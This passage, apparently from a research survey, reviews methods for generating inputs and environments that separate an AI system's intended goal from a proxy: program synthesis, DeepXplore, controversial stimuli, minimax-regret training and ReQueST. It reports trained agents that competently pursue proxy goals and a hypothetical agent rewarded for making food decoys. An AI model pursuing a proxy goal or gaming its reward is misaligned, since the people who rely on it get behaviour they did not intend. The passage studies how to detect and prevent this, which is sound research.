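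So far the learner has been given the situations and has only had to rank them. Program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, offers the cleanest method for finding new ones. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) builds short, loop-free programs from a library of components such as addition and bitwise "and". It uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, software that either finds values meeting a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist.

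The solver first finds a program P that fits all the examples so far. It then looks for a rival program P′ and an input x such that P′ also fits every example but P(x) ≠ P′(x). Lecture slides from Purdue University list such "distinguishing inputs" as part of the method. An oracle, which may be a person or an existing program, supplies the correct output for x, and the two become a new example. The cycle repeats until the solver proves that no such rival and input exist. At that point, every program that can be built from the allowed components and fits the examples behaves exactly like P.

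Seshia, one of the paper's co-authors, uses the task of turning off the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a binary number. In his two examples, 10110 becomes 10000 and 11010 becomes 11000. The first example also fits the rule "keep just the leftmost 1". The second distinguishes the two rules, because keeping just the leftmost 1 would turn 11010 into 10000.

The number of examples a synthesizer needs depends partly on who chooses them. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) connects the problem with the teaching dimension of a set of concepts, which is the smallest number of examples a teacher needs to identify any concept in the set. If the concept is one of 1,024 brightness thresholds, a teacher who knows it needs only two examples, one just above the threshold and one just below, while a learner that chooses its own examples by halving the range each time needs ten.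 An overseer who knows what the learner is unsure about may therefore do better to choose some examples herself.

The solver's guarantee covers only programs that the components can express. It also does not prevent trivial questions, since any input on which two programs differ satisfies the conditions, however odd it looks to the user. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) has users choose from a list of high-level behaviours instead of giving the output for a particular input. Its solver-based system, Socrates, produced the intended program more often, and users answered its questions more accurately.

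Such questions are still needed when language models write the code. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) argues that even a model that writes perfect code cannot know what its user has left unstated. Its system has a language model write a new configuration rule in isolation, then asks the user about specific behaviours to decide where the rule belongs among the existing ones. In *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark, language model agents query a hidden function and refine their programs using an oracle that tests each candidate against that function. This works because the target already exists as a function that a computer can run, which is rarely true of what people want.

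Comparing several programs from one language model can also fail to reveal an ambiguity. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) reports a case in which the task description was ambiguous but came with an example showing the intended reading. Twenty programs sampled from DeepSeek-V3 behaved identically, and all followed the wrong reading. No search for disagreement among them could have found the ambiguity, but running them on the example would have exposed the mistake.

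### Differential testing of neural networks

Solvers have trouble with large neural networks. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) noted in *DeepXplore* that formal verification did not scale to interesting properties of the networks then in use. But for a network, unlike most programs, a computer can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the output. Gradient ascent uses this to change every pixel a little in the direction that raises a chosen score, then recalculates and repeats.

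Pei and colleagues combined gradient ascent with differential testing, an established way of checking software. An engineer runs several compilers on the same program, and if the results differ, at least one compiler has a bug. Nobody needs to know the correct result beforehand. DeepXplore starts from a real input, or seed, that several networks all place in class c. It picks one network j at random and changes the input x so as to increase

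Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and the sum covers every network except j. The formula keeps the other networks at c while pushing network j away from it. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Pei and colleagues added the neuron because searching for disagreement alone might find the same flaw repeatedly.

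They tested 15 networks, three for each of five data sets: handwritten digits, general photographs, driving video, PDF files and Android apps. From 2,000 seed inputs, they found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per network that caused disagreement, at an average of about one a second on a laptop. In one case, darkening a picture of a road made a driving network turn right, into a guardrail, when it should have turned left.

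The evidence for the neuron term is weaker. In three runs on handwritten digits, the term raised the share of activated neurons by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent. The generated digits lay 7 to 30 per cent further from their seeds, which Pei and colleagues count as greater diversity, but inputs further from their seeds don't necessarily reveal different flaws.

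Their closest experiment to a test of rival goals used two networks trained on handwritten digits. For one network, they had relabelled 30 per cent of the 9s as 1s. They searched for inputs that the normal network read as 9 and the other read as 1, then looked for the training pictures most similar to those inputs. This identified 95.6 per cent of the relabelled pictures. The search could trace a difference between two labelling rules back to its source, but they had supplied both rules and knew which digits to target.

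DeepXplore can't find a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought such mistakes unlikely among independently built networks, but the later work on simplicity bias gives reason to doubt that. Pei and colleagues also label new training data by a majority vote of the networks. If two tank detectors had learned brightness and a third had learned tank type, DeepXplore might well find an American tank in sunshine, and the two brightness detectors would outvote the third and label it Soviet.

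### Controversial stimuli

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, had people settle the disagreement instead. They wanted to know which neural networks see the way people do, but good networks agree on nearly all ordinary test pictures, so those pictures could not show this. In one of their examples, which resembles the tank story, a network might tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment.

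A controversial stimulus is an image that two models classify differently with confidence. For models A and B and classes a and b, Golan and colleagues score an image x by

min{ p_A(a | x), 1 − p_A(b | x), p_B(b | x), 1 − p_B(a | x) }.

The score is high only if model A detects class a but not b, while model B detects b but not a. The researchers would have preferred to use expected information gain, but found it hard to calculate for complex networks without strong assumptions. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient of the score and kept images that scored at least 0.75. At least one model must be wrong about any such image, whatever the correct answer is.

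In the first experiment, 30 people saw 720 controversial images from nine models of handwritten digits, along with 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. A generative model, which learns what the images of each class look like, predicted their ratings best. Most discriminative models, which learn only to assign labels, did significantly worse. But the discriminative models did better on the ordinary digits, so testing only on those would have favoured the wrong models. The second experiment used small photographs and seven models, with two batches of 420 controversial images and 30 people per batch. A hybrid of the two types of model predicted these ratings best. In both experiments, other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

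### Inputs that exploit flaws in the models

When Golan and colleagues searched for images that two ordinary discriminative networks would classify differently, they usually got images that meant nothing to people. One network confidently classified what looked like noise as a 3, and the other classified it as a 7. Training one network on pictures without digits didn't prevent this. Such an image is useful for studying vision because it is evidence against both models. But it doesn't help someone find out which of two goals was intended, because a person asked to choose between them would answer "neither".

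Training constrains a network only near its training data. Elsewhere its output is largely accidental, and two networks will differ there even if they have learned the same rule. Since most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise, an unrestricted search can raise its disagreement score without reaching a meaningful picture. In the DeepXplore experiments, Pei and colleagues compared versions of a small digit-recognition network whose training sets differed by only 100 of 60,000 pictures. The search still found an input on which the two disagreed, after about 616 steps on average, though nobody would say that these networks pursued different goals. Disagreement on an input from such a search is therefore weak evidence that two networks have different goals.

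Tests that alter pixels directly have the same weakness. According to *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), they often produce unrealistic artifacts and reveal little about how a system responds when meaningful features change. Abandoning gradients doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) describes DiffChaser, which uses a genetic algorithm to find inputs on which a network disagrees with its compressed version, but the two networks presumably share whatever goal the original learned.

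Restricting the search helps more. Pei and colleagues allowed only changes such as making the whole picture lighter or darker, or adding small black rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens. Testing the tank detector would have required a lighting change, because darkening a picture of a Soviet tank separates brightness from tank type. But someone had to think of changing the lighting before the search could include it. More recent methods search among the images that a generative model can produce, and *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes this shift across the testing of deep learning systems. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six models' predictions of how different two faces would look. The models made similar predictions for random faces, but clearly distinct ones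 for faces that the experimenters had optimized to make the models disagree.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied a restriction of this kind to controversial stimuli in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used four large image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to a picture. An evolutionary search adjusted the inputs of an image generator until two classifiers confidently assigned the resulting image to different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such images, with ten people judging each.

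This time people could answer, and the majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The classifiers matched people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time on images aimed at them. Each choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers, so the four scores have to average about 50 per cent. But one classifier could still have scored much higher than the others, and none did. In a simulation where people's choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent.

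Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other classifiers that had not been used to make the images. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The forced average doesn't affect this comparison, so it is better evidence that the whole family of classifiers has different boundaries from people.

The four original classifiers did better on images aimed at other pairs, agreeing with people 64.6 to 72.0 per cent of the time, but each lost its apparent advantage once the search targeted it. If goal hypotheses behave similarly, a hypothesis can look good because nobody has built a query against it. An overseer should therefore have the generator target their preferred hypothesis before trusting it.

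## Searching simulated environments for places where goals separate

A simulator can produce millions of environments, so a search needs a score to find the few that distinguish between goals. The most developed work uses regret as the score.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Two groups, one led by Lauro Langosco and the other by Rohin Shah, demonstrated goal misgeneralization in trained agents in 2022. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the Langosco group's experiments. During training, agents earned a reward for reaching a yellow diamond in a maze. The experimenters had meant the agents to seek the diamond shape, but when they put a red diamond and a yellow diagonal line in the maze, the trained agents tended to go to the yellow line.

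Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied which training methods prevent this. In their main example, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal for "go to the cheese".

They call each maze, with its own walls, starting point and cheese position, a level. Write V(π; θ) for the expected return of a strategy π in level θ under the true goal. The regret of π in that level is

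G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Each step multiplies later rewards by 0.999, so a mouse that takes the shortest path to cheese 20 steps away gets a return of about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets the same return if the cheese is in the corner, so its regret is 0. If the cheese is somewhere else, it gets nothing, and its regret is 0.98.

A level is non-distinguishing if every strategy that is optimal under the proxy goal is also optimal under the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one strategy that is optimal under the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal. The definition is one-sided because Abdel Sadek and colleagues care only about whether training in a level could penalize pursuing the proxy goal.

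Because of the words "at least one", a level can count as distinguishing even though a mouse with the proxy goal might happen to eat the cheese. Suppose walls block the corner but the mouse can reach the cheese. Every strategy then scores zero under "go to the corner", so all of them are optimal under that goal, including one that ignores the cheese.

### Why average return can leave the proxy goal in place

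Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mix and optimizes for average return. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in that mix and β their share once the agent is in use. The worrying case is when α is near zero and β is near one. Training is never perfect, so suppose it finds a strategy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

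The first theorem in the paper is that if α ≤ ε, at least one of the strategies that training could find pursues the proxy goal in every level and loses more than βC in use. Such a strategy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is too small for training to rule it out. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, the strategy loses at most 0.001 in training but more than 0.9 in use.

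This theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but whether it happens also depends on which strategies are easiest for a network to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how easy the proxy goal was to learn in a maze where that goal was to reach a dish. When the dish and the cheese each appeared once in the network's input, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small values of α. Repeating the dish in several layers of the input made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish.

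### Why minimax regret rules it out

The alternative is to train against an adversary that chooses the mix of levels with the highest regret for whatever strategy the agent has. The agent tries to make this worst case as small as possible:

min over π, max over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where Λ is a mix of levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret in it. This is the minimax regret objective. The second theorem is that any strategy within ε of the minimum comes within ε of the best possible return in use, whatever the mix of levels turns out to be.

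To see why, suppose the agent can see which level it is in. A single strategy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A strategy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε in every mix of levels, including the mix it encounters in deployment. If the mouse ignored the cheese, the adversary would choose levels with the cheese away from the corner, where the mouse's regret would be far above ε.

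The proof does not use the proxy goal, so nobody has to work out beforehand what it might be. Minimax regret requires the true reward function instead of the set of rival hypotheses that DivDis and inverse reward design both need.

The guarantee weakens if the agent can't tell levels apart. Suppose two levels look identical, and going left earns 1 in one and nothing in the other, while going right does the reverse. The agent can only guess, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. Once its regret elsewhere is below 0.5, the objective doesn't reward further improvement there, even if the agent could improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the objective to fix this, following earlier work.

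An adversary that looks for levels with low return doesn't work, because it can choose mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every strategy scores zero in these mazes, so they have no regret and the agent learns nothing from them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the mouse-and-corner world, unsolvable mazes made up about 80 per cent of the adversary's collection for most training mixes, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary randomly generated levels.

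### The training loop

Finding the worst mix exactly is impractical, so the experiments used two approximate methods that other researchers had developed mainly to make agents learn faster and perform well in more places. Both methods keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret, which held 4,096 levels in these experiments.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) alternates between search steps and replay steps. In a search step, it draws new levels from the training mix, runs the agent in them, estimates its regret and adds the levels with the highest estimates to a collection. In a replay step, it draws levels from that collection, trains the agent on them and updates their estimates. PLR can only keep levels it happens to draw from the training mix.

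ACCEL (short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") adds a third step after each replay step. It makes 12 small random changes to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates the agent's regret in the altered levels and keeps those with high estimates. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Once it had found a distinguishing level, however, it could fill the collection with variants of it.

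### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds on 13-by-13 grids. They compared PLR and ACCEL with ordinary training, which drew levels from a fixed mix. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the mix from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also ran training with none and with only distinguishing levels. They then tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

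| World | What earns a reward | Proxy goal | Usual levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

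Below these shares, ordinary training produced agents that did well in the usual levels and badly in the distinguishing ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored the same agents on the proxy goal, the mice were still reaching the corner or the dish, so the failures were not simply due to incompetence.

The share needed varies with the task. Langosco's group found that 2 per cent was enough in a modified version of CoinRun, the platform game Armstrong and colleagues used to test ACE.

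The regret-based methods needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, all of them were robust when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some were robust at lower shares. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. At that share, the published settings imply that training in the two cheese worlds would have drawn about 1.6 million new levels, with only about 16 from the distinguishing generator. ACCEL could use so few because it copied and varied them. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese from square to square in one maze, agents trained with certain methods still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

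The comparison isn't perfectly even, because estimating regret takes extra simulation and roughly doubled the running time. But in the cheese-on-a-dish world, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still prevented less misgeneralization than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, PLR had none to find, and ACCEL's usual edits couldn't make any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed an edit that moved the cheese to a random square or, in the third world, changed the numbers of keys and chests. With this edit, ACCEL filled its collection with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization.

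### Who defines the space of levels

The success at zero is a limited discovery because the simulator's designers had already made the position of the cheese adjustable, and moving it at random nearly always produces a distinguishing level. The minimax theorem covers any shift between training and use, but only among levels in the space that the designers defined. If all of those levels had the cheese in the corner, the theorem would still be true, and a mouse that heads for the corner would have zero regret in every level.

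A partial gap in that space doesn't always cause failure. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels had cheese only within a small square region around the corner, while the tests put it anywhere in the maze. The regret-based methods still prevented misgeneralization in some cases, but ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the region. An agent can therefore generalize from a few examples that separate the goals to more distant cases, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

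A regret-maximizing adversary can combine a simulator's features in ways the simulator's designers didn't anticipate, but it can't add a feature they left out, such as the radio signals in Soares's circuit example.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in every level. In the cheese worlds, a standard algorithm finds the shortest path. In the keys-and-chests world, the experimenters' program checked 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and chests in each level. Most real tasks have no such program, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an estimate of regret that can be used anywhere. The estimate is the best return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there.

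This estimate can fail when the agent has learned the wrong goal. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 3, but the agent always wastes time collecting keys and has never got more than 1. If its current average is also 1, the estimated regret is zero, while the true regret is 2. The estimate is above zero only if the agent has at some point done better than its current average, perhaps by luck.

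The distinguishing levels of the keys-and-chests world contained three chests instead of ten, so luck was rare in them. With the estimated regret, the adversary failed to pick out these levels, and ACCEL did worse than both ordinary training and the simpler PLR. ACCEL's ability to edit levels had been an advantage with exact regret, but here it seems to have helped the adversary follow a biased score further away from the distinguishing levels.

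One possible remedy is to train a second agent to see how well an agent can do in each level. But if the second agent learns the same proxy goal, it will fall short in the same levels, and the estimated regret will again be too low. The second agent needs to do well at the true goal in the levels where the first does not.

### When the reward itself is wrong

All these experiments assume that the reward function stays correct in the new levels. The mouse earns its reward wherever the cheese is, because a few lines of code check whether the two are on the same square. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. They leave methods that treat the true goal as uncertain there to later work.

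A wrong reward could make the search harmful, not just useless. Suppose the food-delivering system that Taylor and colleagues imagined gets its reward whenever its sensors and observer register food. In any level where a decoy is quicker to make than a sandwich, the agent with the highest return makes decoys. An agent that makes real sandwiches there has positive regret under this reward, so the adversary would select those levels, and training on them would teach the agent to stop. Minimax regret makes an agent pursue the stated reward more consistently, which is dangerous if that reward is a proxy.

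Minimax regret addresses cases where people have specified the right reward but training still produces an agent with a different goal. If nobody is sure of the right reward, the search has to produce environments where people's answers reveal what they want.

### Environments that test a designer's reward

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) notes that engineers usually write a reward function that works in a few test environments, then revise it each time they find an environment where it causes bad behaviour. For a driverless car, that environment may be a real road. The paper's method tries to prompt these revisions earlier by proposing environments where the current reward is likely to fail.

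It builds on inverse reward design. After each round, it updates a probability distribution over the reward weights the engineer intends, then scores each possible new environment by how much information it expects to gain from her response. The engineer sees the highest-scoring environment and writes a reward function that works there. In one of the method's two versions, the function must also work in all the earlier environments.

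He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left-hand lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward had six features, including progress, speed and distance from other cars. They compared their method with choosing environments at random and choosing the most crowded ones. When a program simulated the engineer, their method led to lower regret than either alternative. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then took the engineer's place for four rounds with each method. The rewards produced with He and Dragan's method led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and staying on the road.

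Crowding was a poor predictor of difficulty because earlier revisions had already dealt with the obvious problems. In one of the proposed environments, the current reward led to a crash on a fairly empty road with two other cars. In others, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the seven rules. A search for rule violations would not have found these near misses, though the experts rated them among the worst behaviour.

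The method wasn't designed to find failures, but the environments it chose had higher regret than those chosen by the alternatives. This makes sense because an environment is informative when plausible reward functions lead to different driving, and the engineer's current function must then be wrong under some of them. However, choosing by information gain can also produce trivial questions. The test left little room for those because it used only six features, all of which matter for driving, so it doesn't show that informative questions would also be important with thousands of features.

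The program searched by drawing a random set of environments and planning a route in each one for every sampled reward function. It would probably miss an environment that appears once in 100,000 draws. He and Dragan suggest optimizing the features of environments directly, much as ACCEL edits its levels. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding the cases where a reward fails.

Many people would find it difficult to express what they want as a numerical reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has an expert demonstrate the desired behaviour instead. The learner picks an environment, watches the expert act in it, updates its estimate of the reward and picks the next environment. In one example, it has to work out which squares are goals and which are lava. This resembles the maze experiments of Amin and Singh, who showed how few well-chosen environments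 could be needed to determine a reward.

A reward learned in one fixed environment can fail when the way the world works changes slightly. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that choosing the environments made the learned rewards more robust to such changes. The approach depends on experts who can act well in environments they didn't choose. A driver who knows how to behave on a familiar road may still make mistakes in an unusual scene designed by a program, and the learner could take those mistakes as evidence about what she wants.

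### Steering a person towards a revealing choice

A robot in somebody's kitchen can't redesign the kitchen, but its actions affect what the person does next. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, use this to bring about states where the person's candidate goals imply different actions. They score a state s by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

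M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ(s), πⱼ(s)), summed over all pairs i < j.

Here πᵢ(s) gives the probability of each possible next action if the person has goal i, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose D is 1 for completely different predictions and 0 for identical ones. If four goals call for four different moves, the score is 6, one point for each pair of goals. If all four call for the same move, the score is 0. The calculation can also account for earlier actions, because the same step may reveal a lot at one stage of a task and nothing at another.

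In their main test, a robot and a simulated person took turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knew which. The robot looked a few turns ahead and favoured actions that were useful for many meals but left the person a choice that would help reveal the meal. For example, if the meal could be oatmeal or a parfait, the robot might fetch a spoon, which both need. The person then has to fetch salt or sugar, and choosing sugar suggests the parfait.

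A meal took an average of 18.7 steps if none were wasted. With this method, the pair needed an average of 0.70 extra steps, compared with 7.02 when the robot maximized information gain, 9.46 with an earlier version of the method that ignored previous actions, and 11.0 when the robot updated its beliefs without trying to influence the person. Ghose and colleagues had to adapt the information-gain method to their task, and their own robot also had a separate preference for generally useful actions, so these differences don't show that disagreement is a better score than information gain in general. Performance got worse when they removed either the preference for useful actions or the part of the score concerned with the person's goal.

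They also tested a robot seeker that played hide-and-seek against a person secretly following one of several routes. The hider took evasive action whenever it saw the seeker, so its movements while being watched revealed little about its route. The seeker instead showed itself to drive the hider towards a place where its next move would reveal the route, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. On physical robots, with a researcher controlling the hider, the seeker needed about 27 steps to catch it. Searching at random took 39 more steps, and simply approaching the hider took 24 more.

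Both tests gave the robot a complete list of goals and models of how people pursue them. The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds. A cook preparing a dish that wasn't among the 30 might also fetch sugar, and the robot would become more confident that the dish was a parfait.

### Learned world models

All of these searches need an environment, and writing simulators by hand is slow. One alternative is a world model, a network that learns from recorded experience to predict what will happen next, so that an agent can practise inside its predictions. He and Dragan allow for environments that come from a generative model of the world. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say their kind of training could take place in simulators, generative models or learned world models. They cite several examples from 2024 and 2025, including one that uses an image-generating network as a real-time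 game engine.

World models could widen the search considerably, because nobody would have to program each feature that the search varies, such as the position of the cheese. A model trained on enough video might be able to show a kitchen with the lights out or a road with a sofa on it. But the driving and maze experiments both ran in hand-written simulators with known rules, and neither paper measures how accurate a learned model is in rare events. It is therefore unclear how far their results would apply to world models.

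Rare events are a particular concern because a world model has the least data about them and must fill in what is missing. For example, a model trained on recordings of a house where the cellar door was always shut would have to generate the inside of the cellar without any footage of it.

Searching for high regret could make a world model's errors a bigger problem. Suppose one level in 1,000 contains an error that creates false regret, such as letting a car drive through a wall to reach its destination sooner, and one level in 100,000 separates the intended goal from a proxy. Among 100,000 levels, the search would find about 100 errors and one useful case. Training on the errors might teach the agent to drive at walls, and an overseer reviewing the results would spend almost all her time on impossible scenes. Engineers could check a suspicious scene by recreating it with real objects, but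 the dangerous scenes they most need to check are the hardest to recreate.

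## Generating images and behaviour with learned models

A search over raw pixels often produces images that look like noise, and a search in a hand-written simulator can only vary what a programmer made adjustable. A search can instead use a generative model, which learns from recorded examples how probable different images or sequences of events are and can produce new ones. The search can then favour realistic candidates.

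Situations that distinguish between possible goals are missing from the training data, so a model of that data will usually assign them low probability. An American tank in sunshine and a field of random pixels are both unlike the Army's photographs, but only the tank is worth asking about. Someone therefore has to decide how improbable the situations produced by the search may be.

### How ReQueST builds a query

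Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, made this choice an explicit setting in their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). In ReQueST, a person gives feedback on behaviour that no agent has yet carried out.

They illustrate the purpose with the trolley problem. A train is running towards some people, and the conductor can divert it onto another track. One rule is to harm as few people as possible. Another is never to divert the train towards anybody.

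| People on the current track | People on the other track | "Harm the fewest" | "Never divert towards people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Divert | Divert |
| 0 | 2 | Stay | Stay |
| 1 | 4 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 1 | Divert | Stay |

If only cases like the first three are common in training, the two rules will fit the labels for those cases equally well, however many are collected. A single label for the fourth case would distinguish the rules, so ReQueST tries to construct that case instead of waiting for it to occur.

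It first needs a model of the environment. In the experiments, an agent took random actions, and Reddy and colleagues used the recordings to train a model of how episodes start and what each action leads to. For a trajectory τ, meaning a sequence of states s and actions a, the model gives

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

If the states are images, a second network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and turns such lists back into images. The search can then adjust a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

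ReQueST also trains an ensemble of reward models, which had four members in these experiments. Each model estimates the probabilities that a step is good, unsafe or neutral, and each category has a fixed reward (1, −10 and 0 in one task). If the ensemble's average is 80 per cent good, 10 per cent unsafe and 10 per cent neutral, the predicted reward is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so a small chance that a step is unsafe can outweigh a large chance that it is good.

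Ideally, the method would ask whichever question most improved the agent's later performance. Reddy and colleagues could not calculate that, partly because they assumed no knowledge of the environment where the agent would end up. They used four acquisition functions as substitutes:

- Jᵤ is high where the reward models disagree. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between each model's prediction and the ensemble's mean.
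- J₊ is the total predicted reward. It brings up behaviour that the ensemble considers excellent, so that the person can object if it isn't.
- J₋ is the same total with the sign reversed. It brings up behaviour that the ensemble considers dangerous, which is often rare in the training data.
- Jₙ is high for trajectories unlike those the person has already labelled.

Jᵤ is ln 2, or about 0.69, if two of the four models are certain that diverting the train is good and the other two are certain that it is unsafe, and zero if all four agree. For a single step, the formula gives the expected information gain about which model is right, provided all four are equally likely.

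But simplicity bias can lead all four models to learn the same wrong rule, and Jᵤ can't expose the mistake when the models agree. J₊ still works in that case because it doesn't depend on disagreement. With J₊, a person checks the behaviour that the ensemble rates highest, which may look absurd even when every model gives it a high score.

For each acquisition function J, ReQueST looks for the trajectory that maximizes

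J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes improbability. In their test on handwritten digits, Reddy and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for the uncertainty queries, so an image ten times less probable had to score about 0.23 higher on Jᵤ to be chosen. With four models, Jᵤ can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39, so the search would accept an image up to about a million times less probable if the models disagreed completely about it. With λ = 0, the formula gives realism no weight, and with λ = ∞, every step has to follow from the last according to the learned model.

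The person labels each step of the selected trajectories, the reward models train on the enlarged set of labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. An agent then plans its actions using the learned rewards.

### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, using a program in place of the person in each. They compared it with methods limited to queries about behaviour from the training environment.

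In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal region on a square map and avoid a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right corner, near the trap, during testing. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods rarely encountered the trap in training and learned nothing about it. Their agents ended up in it 75 per cent of the time.

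The navigation queries also revealed a mistake in the reward model before it could cause harm. The example trajectories led up and to the right into the goal, so the reward model predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The first queries that maximized predicted reward therefore fell in the upper right corner, beyond the goal. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error. Later, the uncertainty queries gathered along the edges of the goal and the trap. Labels there determine the exact shape of each region, much as the answers to the tank detector's queries determined its brightness threshold.

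The second task was to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than a method that asked about images from the training environment. Its uncertainty queries were ambiguous but still looked like digits, unlike many of the images that Golan and colleagues found.

The third task was a racing game seen from above. The two environments were the same, but the comparison methods seldom left the road and so collected few examples of unsafe driving. ReQueST produced such examples by design and again performed better. Leaving out J₋ reduced its performance more than leaving out any other acquisition function.

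The best value of λ depended on the task. In navigation, λ = 0 worked but λ = ∞ did not. An intermediate value was best for the digits, and strict feasibility was best for racing. Without that constraint, the search for novelty drove the car to the white void at the edge of the map. The racing queries could be incomprehensible even at high finite values of λ, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each query from a real recorded state and tie its later steps more closely to the model's predictions.

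In both tasks where the test differed from training, the search already had access to the situations missing from training. Reddy and colleagues mention in a footnote that they trained the MNIST generator on all ten digits, including the five they withheld from the task. The search therefore had to find a zero or a four among images the generator could already produce. Nobody had shown that a generator trained only on the digits 5 to 9 could produce them.

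For the navigation result, Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of motion by hand instead of using a learned generator. With λ = 0, a query could place the agent anywhere on the map in one step, although a real step covered at most a hundredth of the map's width. They describe this task as a sanity check, designed so that λ = 0 should succeed and λ = ∞ should fail. The result shows that asking about unvisited places can prevent accidents, but not that a learned model can generate those places.

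Synthetic questions also have no advantage when the data already cover the relevant cases. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation reward models in their training environments, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

### People rating imagined behaviour

The results with simulated users did not show whether people could label the generated scenes, because a program can label a blurred or impossible scene as easily as a clear one. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with paid contractors in a three-dimensional world seen through the agent's eyes. The agent had to eat three apples, one of which was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

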